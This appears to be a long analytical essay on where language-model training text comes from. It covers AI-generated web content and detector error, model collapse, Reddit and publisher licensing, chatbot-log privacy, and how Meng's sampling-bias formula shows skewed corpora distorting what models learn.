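On the wider web, a growing share of the remaining public text comes from AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. Its sample was 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives going back to 2019, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

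The one-quarter figure includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot revised. These count the same as pages that no human ever read, so the figure isn't the share of words that AI wrote. The distinction matters for a study of opinion, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint about a school is still expressing her own opinion.

Other estimates are hard to compare with this one because they measure different things. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, in which about 9 percent showed signs of AI use. They also cite the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stopped rising in early 2025. That finding is compatible with a total that is growing faster than ever. Suppose AI writes a constant 40 percent of new pages and a quarter of all pages are replaced each year.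 A web that starts with 10 percent AI pages will have 17.5 percent a year later.

AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest important links. It appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group, compared with 11.6 percent in the best-connected group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least connected groups hold about 70 percent of the pages and account for nearly 80 percent of the growth. They include personal sites and local clubs, and probably small parenting forums, but also businesses such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. When AI rewrites a business's price list, no conversation is lost from the crawl. Visokay and colleagues did not report forums separately, so the share of AI text in public discussion may be much higher or lower than 24 percent.

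### How detectors err

AI detectors look for habits of style that language models share, and people have some of the same habits. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is

p·s + (1 − p)·f.

If 10 percent of pages are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of human pages will flag 13.5 percent of all pages. A third of the flagged pages will have been written by humans.

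These error rates vary with the kind of text. Binoculars, one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15 percent of the AI text in a test on non-English text, so they used it only on English pages. The other, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged human text less often than Binoculars on government and university sites but more often on .com sites. The researchers estimated such errors partly from pages crawled before 2022. Hardly any of those pages can contain AI text, so almost every one that a detector flags is a mistake. They then corrected the later results for these errors, so their estimate is more trustworthy than a plain count of flagged pages.

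Even after the correction, the estimates for 2019 range from 0.8 to 4.9 percent, depending on how well connected the sites are, although the true figure must have been close to zero. The 2026 estimate could be too high by a similar amount. It could also be too low, if new models write in ways the detectors don't recognise.

If a developer deletes everything a detector flags, the detector's errors will affect what remains in the corpus. The corpus would lose a complaint that a parent wrote and had a chatbot tidy up, along with text by some people who have never used AI but happen to write like it.

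### Training on the output of earlier models

Models that train on today's web learn partly from text generated by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on text from the one before. They called the result "model collapse", a gradual decline in which rare content disappears first.

Suppose that one forum post in a thousand comes from someone who regrets staying on at school. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes a thousand new posts. The chance that none of them expresses the regret is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on those posts can't learn the view, and neither can later models trained only on the second model's output. If the view survives the first round, it can still be lost in any later one.

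Models collapse only if developers throw the original human posts away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models collapsed when they trained on model output instead of human text, but not when they trained on both. Training on the web is closer to training on both, because Common Crawl keeps its old archives and many developers combine them. People also select and correct chatbot text before they publish it, so AI text on the web is not a random sample of what models write. The 24 percent estimate is therefore no reason to expect that the next models will collapse.

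A model can avoid collapse and still learn a distorted picture of what people think. Suppose 1% of human pages express some view and no AI pages do. Once AI text makes up a quarter of the corpus, the view appears on only 0.75% of pages, even though every human page is still there.

The loss is probably larger on questions that old archives don't cover, such as how AI affects office apprenticeships. A crawler can find only recent pages on these questions, and AI text is probably more common in recent pages than in the archive as a whole.

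## Who can train on closed conversation

Text that is missing from the open crawl may still reach some companies' training data. A developer can buy it from the site that holds it. A company that runs a social network can train on its own users' posts, and a chatbot company can train on what people type into its product. Each route recovers text from different speakers, and most open and academic developers can't use any of them on a large scale.

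### What Reddit sells

Reddit is the best-known seller of conversation. In February 2024, on the day it filed to go public, it announced that it would license its content to Google for $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). It made a deal with OpenAI that spring. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts the OpenAI deal at $60 million a year as well, while Asianet Newsable gives about $130 million for the two deals together. Reddit has about 130 million daily visitors, so the two companies together pay roughly a dollar a year per daily visitor.

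These contracts are close to running out. At the end of 2025, Reddit was still owed $143.7 million under contracts of more than a year, mainly for content licensing. It expected $118.9 million in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027, according to the revenue note in its annual accounts (Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026)). At the 2026 rate, the 2027 amount would cover about two and a half months.

It is uncertain whether Reddit will renew its AI deals. Quartz (2026) reported in July, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Reddit and Google were discussing a renewal but that Reddit had also talked internally about ending Google's right to train on its posts. Google's AI answers often save people from clicking through to a forum. Investors had hoped for new contracts, and Reddit's shares fell 21 percent when its next results included none (The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026)).

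Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports that Reddit earned $48 million in "other revenue", the category that includes licensing, from July to September. This was 35 percent more than a year earlier but only about 5 percent of the company's total revenue, so Reddit could afford to let a licence lapse. But search engines were sending it fewer visitors, and the company warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth by the end of the year.

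A company that sells its users' conversations needs visitors because some of them start posting. Sherwood News, citing Bloomberg, reported that Reddit wanted its next deals to have variable prices and to encourage users of the buyers' AI products to contribute to Reddit. The second condition suggests that Reddit's management worries about its future supply of posts, which would be reasonable after Stack Overflow's collapse.

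A more expensive deal wouldn't necessarily put more conversation into training. Wells Fargo analysts forecast that the two renewals could bring in $550 million a year, partly because they expect Reddit's data to be useful for "AI inference", the stage at which a finished model answers questions. A chatbot can look up a thread and summarise it for a user even if no model has trained on it. News reports about licensing often give a single price for training and inference combined.

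While negotiating with its largest customers, Reddit has been closing the free ways to get its posts. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Reddit's announcement that it would end RSS feeds, which let programs fetch new posts, on 13 November 2026 because scrapers were abusing them. Reddit will start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and end public access to its API in March. Developers had registered about 14,000 apps by October, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Companies that already pay seem likely to keep their access, judging by the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

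Some members are leaving as a result. Tsai quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who follows Reddit through RSS and planned to stop using the site when the feeds ended. Johnson regretted having to close the public forum where he supports his product. Losing one small forum hardly affects a corpus, but it shows how a barrier against scrapers can also drive away people who write posts.

A developer that pays for a Reddit licence can fill a gap in the open crawl, but the licence can't correct for who writes on Reddit and who doesn't. If a mother now asks her question in a class WhatsApp group, it appears in neither the licensed data nor the crawl.

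### Stack Overflow and the news publishers

Stack Overflow announced a partnership with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI that May, but did not disclose the price of either. Some members tried to delete or deface their old answers in protest, and moderators suspended several accounts. Members publish under a Creative Commons licence that already lets others reuse their answers with credit, so the buyers were paying largely for convenient, up-to-date access. The contracts cover a large archive but provide little new material, because members have almost stopped posting questions.

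News publishers have signed many more agreements. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A year later the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. These sums are of the same order as Reddit's, but the deals cover articles rather than conversation.

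A newspaper article about teenagers who leave school for apprenticeships might quote two parents, a head teacher and a minister. The reporter chose them and an editor cut what they said, whereas the forty parents in the forum thread decided for themselves to post. News therefore adds well-checked facts and the views of people journalists consider worth quoting, but very little unplanned talk. It is also easier to replace, because other sites repeat the same stories, as Fan and colleagues found.

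### Lawsuits over text that nobody licensed

Reddit's prices depend on whether its customers could have taken the posts for free. In 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's bots had copied its forums to train Claude. Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright dispute and moved the case to federal court. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The judge held that Reddit's claims concerned broken access rules, burdened servers, misleading statements and interference with its promises to users, all of which differ from copying.

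The difference matters because AI companies usually defend training as "fair use", which is a defence to copyright claims, not to breach of contract. If Reddit wins, developers will have more reason to obey the clauses in terms of service that crawlers now generally ignore. Reddit hasn't won yet, and the order decided only which court should hear the case. The judge wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but based this on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain".

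In its other case, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a scraping company, of taking its posts to sell to the AI search company Perplexity. A Manhattan judge let most of the suit go ahead in the summer of 2026 (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). SerpApi allegedly collected the posts from Google's search results (MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). A site that wants people to find it through Google has to let Google display some of its text, and scrapers can copy that text without visiting the site.

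A California judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors who said it had pirated their work (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The settlement equals 25 years of Google's payments to Reddit, but it compensates authors for past copying and adds no new conversation to any training corpus. A federal appeals court ruled against a legal research startup that had used Westlaw's content, but that ruling doesn't settle who can train on closed conversation. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

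People who write on forums have little say in who trains on their posts. They usually keep the copyright, but a single post is worth far too little to sue over, so the site's owner negotiates the terms and members find out later.

### Why private messages stay out

None of these deals is known to include private messages, partly because the company that runs the service often can't read them. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the people in the chat can read them, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has no readable archive of the mother's class group to license or train on.

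Even when a company holds readable messages, the law makes them hard to sell. American federal law generally bars a messaging service from giving the contents to outsiders unless the sender or a recipient agrees, and European rules protect the confidentiality of communications more strictly. California's privacy law lists the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive personal information, alongside health data and precise location. Group chats are harder still because they have many authors. To get everyone's permission to use a whole chat among thirty parents, a developer would need all thirty to agree, and a parent who had confided something about her child would be the most likely to refuse.

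Licensing therefore mostly gives developers more of what people were already willing to say publicly. It can give them access to posts behind a crawler block or a login wall, but not to conversations that have moved to private messages.

### Platforms that train on their own users

A company that owns a platform doesn't need to buy or crawl its data, and most such companies say they train on public posts but not on messages. King, Klyman and colleagues report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Meta, on its privacy page for generative AI, says it uses posts, photos and captions from its products but not private messages. However, if anyone in a private chat shares messages with Meta's assistant, Meta may train on those messages, so one member of a group can expose something that another member wrote.

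X's terms have let it train AI on users' posts since November 2024, and in June 2025 X barred outside developers from training models on them. LinkedIn trains on profiles and public posts but says it leaves out private messages. Google told users in November 2025 that it did not train Gemini on their Gmail. Outsiders can't check most of these statements, because none of the companies publishes its training data.

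The rules also depend on where a person lives. Meta delayed training on Europeans' posts for about a year at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It began in May 2025 with adults' public posts, after offering people a form to object. Americans got no equivalent form. X agreed in 2024 to stop using certain posts by Europeans after the same regulator took it to court. LinkedIn at first left Europeans out, then included them from November 2025 unless they opted out. If the Europeans who object are those who worry most about privacy, these companies will have a more selective sample of Europeans than of Americans.

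This route gives Meta a great deal that the open crawl lacks. But an owner can't train on posts that people decided not to write. Unless X's owner corrects for it, its training data will also reflect the political imbalance that came with the decline in posting there.

### Six companies and their users' chats

Chatbots give developers conversation that was never public. King and colleagues studied what six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, do with it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, starting from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and following links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to see what a user would see. They coded the documents by hand,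 and a second person reviewed each one.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is good for five of them, but Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot that it may use people's interactions to improve "our services, including AI models", yet their table lists the company's practice as "not specified". The paper is also inconsistent about Google, which offers no clear way to opt out according to the text but does offer one according to the table.

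A privacy policy describes what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does. The policies often say that the company "may" train on chats. King and colleagues take this to mean that it does, unless the company says otherwise. That is a reasonable warning to users but weak evidence about what a corpus contains. None of the documents states how many chats were used in training, or at what stage.

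The largest change came just before publication. Anthropic had trained on chats only when the user explicitly agreed, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless the user refused. Without this change, the finding would have covered five companies instead of six. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses and for five years otherwise.

Defaults and exceptions affect whose conversations are in the logs. Companies that buy chatbot accounts for their staff are usually excluded unless they opt in, so the logs lack much workplace conversation. Microsoft leaves out users it knows to be under 18, Google includes teenagers only if they agree, and Anthropic doesn't allow them to have accounts. A teenager's question about leaving school is therefore less likely to be in some of these corpora than a parent's question about the same decision. People who worry about privacy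 can also opt out or avoid chatbots altogether.

Privacy filters may also remove useful details from chats. Microsoft says it strips names, phone numbers, addresses and "sensitive personal data" before training. If that includes health information, a message from a woman who left university because of depression might lose the detail that makes her advice useful. King and colleagues found no other company that described filtering chats this way, though others may do it without saying so.

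A few chats have ended up in public by accident. OpenAI let search engines index conversations that people had shared by link, then withdrew the feature after complaints. Amazon also let search engines find shared chats, with the user's name removed. A crawler could have collected both, but people choose which chats to share, so these would be an unrepresentative sample of what they ask.

### What users think of their chats

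In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. When asked to rate the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information, 82 percent rated their chatbot conversations sensitive (60 percent) or highly sensitive (22 percent). Respondents considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

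On average, the 300 people doubted that their chats would stay private, but many discussed private matters anyway. Of the 300, 47 percent had asked for health advice, 35 percent had discussed their finances and 27 percent had used ChatGPT for mental health support. A researcher training on the logs would therefore have material on many subjects that people avoid under their own names, though nobody measured how much these people withheld from the chatbot.

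The respondents also each judged 30 short scenarios in which someone received their chats for some purpose. They rated the scenarios 37.6 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 means entirely appropriate. Ratings did not differ detectably between a hospital and a large technology company as the recipient, or between training future models and improving the product as the purpose. Ratings were higher when the recipient had asked for consent, made the chats anonymous or removed personal details.

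These safeguards had small effects, although Tran and colleagues present them as what matters to users. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking first, and leaving in personal details lowered it by about 2. Even with every safeguard in place, the estimated rating for sharing all of someone's chats with a hospital was only about 41. The ratings may have stayed low partly because people in the scenarios learned only that they had been asked for consent, not that they had given it.

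The sample came from an online panel and had a larger share of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole, so the 82 percent is not a national figure. Still, the result suggests that training by default conflicts with what many users would choose. If regulators or public pressure led companies to ask first, the logs would include only chats from people who agreed, and those people might well differ from the rest.

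### How talking to a chatbot differs

Suppose the mother asks ChatGPT about the apprenticeship instead. She might explain more than she would have on the forum, including her son's marks, the family's debts and her husband's opinion. The log would then describe one family's problem more fully than any thread did, but it wouldn't include replies from the forty parents. It would have the chatbot's answer, based partly on older threads in which such parents did reply to questions about leaving school at sixteen.

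About half of that log is therefore a model's own writing. If a developer trains on both sides of it, the next model learns partly from the previous one's answers, as it does from AI text on the web. Training only on the user's side would avoid this, but that side is mostly requests. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 96 percent used ChatGPT to search for information, 65 percent for writing and editing, and 52 percent for advice. A model could learn a lot from those messages about what people need and how they describe it, but much less about how they answer one another.

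Disagreement also takes a different form in chatbot logs. A user may correct a chatbot, and those corrections are useful for training. But the chatbot has no children, no reputation among the parents and no past quarrels with them. On the forum, a father who regretted his apprenticeship could contradict one who was proud of his, and other parents could decide which to believe. A log of one person and a chatbot can't contain that exchange unless the user describes it.

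Users' ratings of answers can partly substitute for forum votes. King and colleagues list Anthropic and Google as companies whose policies say they train on user feedback. Developers can collect far more ratings than any forum collected votes, but each rating comes from the person who asked, who may simply like what she was told. Forum votes come from other readers, who have no stake in her decision.

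The logs also cover different subjects. Of those surveyed, 19 percent had discussed politics with ChatGPT and 9 percent religion, far fewer than had discussed their health. Chat logs may replace some of the missing talk about illness and money but add few examples of how people argue over immigration.

### How much private text there is

The usual estimate, from Villalobos and colleagues (2024) in *Will we run out of data?*, is that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. That forecast is now partly out of date, because developers have since turned to synthetic text and reinforcement learning, but it helps explain why companies began paying for archives in 2024.

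There is probably more private text than public text, though nobody can count it directly. In 2020 WhatsApp said it carried about 100 billion messages a day. If an average message has 10 tokens, which is only a guess, that makes a trillion tokens a day, and WhatsApp alone would carry as much text as the public stock in about ten months. Email, other messaging apps and the years since 2020 would add much more.

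The comparison overstates how much private text is usable. Villalobos and colleagues adjusted their estimate of the public stock for quality and repetition, while the WhatsApp count includes every "ok", forwarded joke and photograph sent without text. A developer's filters would remove most of it. But even if only a tenth remained, WhatsApp would produce the equivalent of the public stock in a little over eight years, and nearly all of it would be conversation between people who know each other. No company can train on that text at present, because even WhatsApp can't read it.

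### Who has which slice

The table lists the sources that King and colleagues found in the six companies' policies. "Not stated" means a company's policies didn't mention the source or were ambiguous about it, so the company may still use it.

| Developer | Users' chats | Data from its other platforms | Licensed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
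| Google | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

The policies are incomplete, as the Google row shows, since Google has a Reddit licence. But the companies do have access to different conversations. Meta can train on family news from Facebook that OpenAI has no right to use. OpenAI has licensed Reddit threads and the chats from ChatGPT, which had 700 million users in August 2025. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which the study left out, has the posts on X. Two models could therefore differ in what they have learned about ordinary people because their makers own different businesses.

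Academic groups and most developers of open models don't own conversation platforms and can't afford to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its data. They can use a few public collections of chatbot conversations, but these are small and carry risks. One of them, ShareGPT, is no longer available because it contained people's social security numbers. For most conversation data, these groups depend on Common Crawl and on older copies of sites that have since closed. They will lose another source when Reddit ends its public API in March 2027, though Reddit's paying customers appear likely to keep their access.

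This inequality also limits what outside researchers can find out. They can inspect FineWeb or Olmo's corpus, so most measurements of what is missing come from open data. But a forum that has disappeared from FineWeb may still be in a commercial model's training data under a licence, and a model trained on billions of private chats may have biases that no open corpus would reveal. Measurements of the open web are therefore much less reliable for the commercial chatbots most people use than for models that depend on open data.

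## How a biased sample distorts what a model learns

Web crawls, licensed Reddit data and chatbot logs all overrepresent some people, so none of them is a random sample of what people think. Collecting more text does little to correct this, even though trillions of tokens should contain every common opinion many times over. Survey statisticians have shown why, and much of their reasoning also applies to training text.

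### Three parts of a sampling error

As Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that is in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the view across the population, which is 0.5 when half the population holds it. The correlation ρ measures how strongly holding the view is correlated with being in the sample.

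To prove the formula, let G be 1 if a person holds the view and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. The sample mean is the average of R × G over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ, so dividing it by f gives the formula. The proof uses only algebra, so the formula holds for a poll, a forum or a crawl, however people came to be in it.

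In a random sample from a population of N people, the correlation ρ is typically about 1/√N, which is tiny for a whole country. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, ρ can be larger. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election, meaning they were very slightly less likely to take part. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

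COVID-19 vaccination allowed an unusually clear test of survey accuracy, because official records showed how many people had received a first dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three American surveys with those records. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of people with a first dose by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by only about 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

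All three surveys had corrected for some differences between their respondents and the public. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39 percent of adults. The lack of an education adjustment can't fully explain the surveys' errors, because the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race and was still off by 14 points.

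*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the same team's work, objected that ρ doesn't separate sampling bias from other survey errors, such as false answers, and that a rise in ρ doesn't necessarily mean the sampling got worse. This is a fair caution about identifying the cause of the errors, but the estimates were wrong either way. Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with about 2,700 respondents had an average error of 14 percent, compared with 37 percent for one with about 25,000.

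### A thousand parents

Suppose 500 of 1,000 parents think leaving school at sixteen for an apprenticeship is a sensible choice, and the other 500 disagree. If 14 percent of the parents in favor post about it on a public forum, compared with 6 percent of those against, the forum will have 70 posters in favor and 30 against.

A reader of the forum would conclude that 70 percent of parents hold A, which is 20 points too high. With f at 0.1, the square root in Meng's formula is 3, so ρ is 0.2 / (3 × 0.5), or about 0.133. This correlation is weak by everyday standards, but it makes reading all 100 posters only about as accurate as asking six parents at random. A random sample of n parents has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.2 when n is about 6.

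A bigger forum would not help. In a country with ten million such parents, a million would post and 70 percent of them would support A, but their posts would still give an estimate only about as accurate as asking six parents chosen at random. The standard formula would give a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point, so an analyst who ignored the bias would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

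If people then move to closed channels, the effect depends on which of them go.

| Who leaves the forum | Posters left | Share for A | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 70% | 0.133 |
| Half of each side | 50 | 70% | 0.092 |
| Half of those against A | 85 | 82% | 0.197 |
| Half of those for A | 65 | 54% | 0.020 |

When both sides leave at the same rate, the forum loses half its posters but becomes no more misleading about A. When A's supporters leave, it becomes more accurate. Counts of missing posts, such as those for Stack Overflow, are therefore not enough alone to show that a corpus has become less representative. In the second row, ρ changes but the error doesn't, which also supports the point in *Big data, big problems*.

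The example so far counts each poster once, but in pretraining a poster's weight depends on how many tokens they write. If A's supporters each write five times as much as the others, they produce 350 of every 380 posts, or 92 percent of the text. Pew found much larger differences in volume among real Twitter users.

### What weighting can repair

A researcher who knew the posting rates could undo these distortions. She would first count each person once, which lowers A's share from 92 to 70 percent, and then weight each poster by one divided by that person's chance of posting. Each of A's 70 supporters then represents 1/0.14, or about 7.1 parents, and each of the 30 others represents 1/0.06, or about 16.7. Each group totals 500, so the estimate for A is the correct 50 percent.

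This only works if the rates are right. If the researcher thought that 4 percent of the others posted, rather than 6 percent, the 30 would stand for 750 parents and the estimate for A would fall to 40 percent. Meng warns that such estimates are extremely sensitive to errors in the weights, because a small estimated probability produces a very large weight.

The rates at which different groups post can't be estimated from the forum itself, because everyone on it has posted. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that the size of the bias in a machine-learning dataset likewise can't be estimated from the sample alone. Pollsters can check their samples against the result after an election. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans whose organisers had chosen respondents to match the adult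 population on traits such as gender and race. The unweighted sample still underestimated Trump's vote, and its 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people would. Weights based partly on how people had actually voted removed the error, but these were available only after the election.

Chooi also tried a correction that pollsters could have used before the 2024 election. Chooi used the average ρ from the 2016 survey to estimate the 2024 survey's error, then subtracted it. This cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state results from 13 points to 5, because Trump voters avoided the survey to a similar degree in both years. Forums have no equivalent of an election result, so a developer usually has no earlier ρ to use.

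### What weighting cannot repair

Now suppose that 10 of the 30 parents who reject A pretend to support it, perhaps because most of the forum supports it. The forum then shows 80 supporters out of 100. Pretending doesn't change a parent's chance of posting, so each of the 10 still stands for 16.7 parents. With the same correct weights, A's estimated support is 500 real supporters plus 167 false ones, or 67 percent.

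Meng's formula assumes that the recorded answers are accurate. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) extends it to weighted data that contain wrong values. The error then consists of selection error, which good weights can remove, and misreporting error, which they can't. In the parents' case, the misreporting error is the weighted share of people who falsely claim to hold A. Weighting raises it from 10 to 17 points, because these people belong to the group that the weights enlarge, but still improves the overall estimate, from 80 to 67 percent.

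A researcher who had to guess each poster's rate from the view the poster stated would get 63 percent. This is closer to the truth only because giving the pretenders the wrong weight happens to offset part of the error from their false answers.

### From posters to probabilities

Nobody computes an average opinion when training a language model, but next-token training has a similar effect. Suppose that in the training text the question "Should he take the apprenticeship?" is followed by "Yes" 92 percent of the time and "No" 8 percent of the time. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

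−0.92 · log q − 0.08 · log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest, at about 0.28, when q is 0.92. A model that gave each answer 50 percent, matching the split among the thousand parents, would have a loss of about 0.69. Training would therefore push the model away from the parents' even split and towards the 92 percent found in the text.

The same holds for whole documents. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pretraining produces a base model that approximates the distribution of its training text. If that text comes from several sources, the distribution is a weighted mixture of them:

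p(text) = w₁ · p₁(text) + w₂ · p₂(text) + …,

where each w is a source's share of the training tokens and each p describes what that source's text is like. When a prompt gives no hint of the source, these shares set the model's default answer.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to this by training small models from scratch on a mix of correct and wrong solutions to mathematical problems. When the wrong solutions to a type of problem all followed one rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models gave the two almost equal probability. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent followed it, they did so in 90 percent of pairs.

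The models learned random mistakes less readily than consistent ones. When the training data was split evenly between correct answers and random mistakes, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59 percent of the probability, though smaller models did not favor it. An opinion that many posters share is more like a consistent rule than a random mistake, so training would probably not discount it for being unrepresentative. This is an inference from experiments on arithmetic and algebra, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

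A model's answers can also be more one-sided than its probabilities. If it assigns "Yes" a probability of 70 percent and always outputs the more likely answer, it will output "Yes" every time.

### Rare talk and absent talk

A model weights its sources differently depending on the prompt. Suppose a corpus has two sources. Former apprentices wrote 10 percent of the text, and 90 percent of their answers favour leaving school. Teachers wrote the rest, and 20 percent of their answers favour it. Without clues about who is writing, the model should give an answer in favour of leaving school a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27 percent. If the prompt contains building-site slang that is twenty times as common in the apprentices' writing, the chance that an apprentice wrote the text rises from 10 to about 69 percent, and the probability of an answer in favour rises to about 68 percent. A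 minority view in the corpus can therefore still be the most likely answer when the prompt resembles the writing of people who hold it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) made such clues explicit in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* by putting each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training. They then tested one of their models, with 1.6 billion parameters, by putting different addresses in front of its prompts. It scored 60.9 percent on a common-sense test with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. It also reduced toxicity, though by less, in an ordinary model trained without addresses.

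Prompting for a rare source works only if the model has learned something from it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the details. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and recall began to rise only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

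Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity where it lowers the average loss most, so a rare source may get none until its share of the training data passes a threshold. The threshold falls as models grow, so large models can learn from much rarer sources. Opinions are probably also easier to learn than birth dates, because a single pattern covers many posts. Details of an unusual life, such as how one small training scheme treated its apprentices, are more like the biographies, and a model could fail to learn them even though they are in the corpus.

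Reweighting alone cannot correct for talk that is missing altogether. If parents in a class WhatsApp group never post in public, their posting rate is zero, and their weight, which is one divided by that rate, is undefined. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper about collections of chatbot prompts, gives the example of a collection that has only English requests. Reweighting those requests cannot show how people behave in other languages without some further assumption.

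A model asked to write a parents' group chat will write one even if it was trained on few real ones, whereas a pollster with no data on a group can leave a blank in the table. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the people and characters in its text. It could therefore assemble a plausible chat from forum threads, novels and the few private messages that people have published. The chat might have the right tone but show parents admitting to doubts more or less often than they really do, and nobody could detect the error without real chats for comparison.

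For isolated facts, a model's minimum expected error rate can be calculated. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This figure doesn't carry over to private talk, because conversation has more regular patterns than birthdays do, and a model can learn from them.

### Where the comparison with surveys fails

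Meng's formula describes one step, the sampling of a population. Training text goes through several more steps, and each can shift the balance of views in either direction.

Quality filters then select from the posts again. If a filter keeps 20 percent of the posts by A's supporters, perhaps because they are short and chatty, and 60 percent of the others, then 14 posts for A and 18 against remain. A's share falls from 70 to 44 percent, so the filter reverses the majority even though it doesn't select by opinion. The formula still works if "being in the sample" means passing the filter, but a survey of who posts would then give the wrong ρ.

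Removing duplicates from training data reduces fifty identical posts to one, though a pollster would count them as fifty people. Suppose 70 people post in support of A and 30 post against it. If 45 of the supporters pasted the same paragraph on separate pages, removing the copies would leave 26 posts for A and 30 against. Posts that gave the same opinion in different words would all stay.

A developer who shows a model the same document seven times, as the Olmo team does with its best pages, gives that document's writer seven times the influence. In one of Gu and colleagues' standard runs, the biographies made up a tenth of the training text, and the model went through all of them about 100 times.

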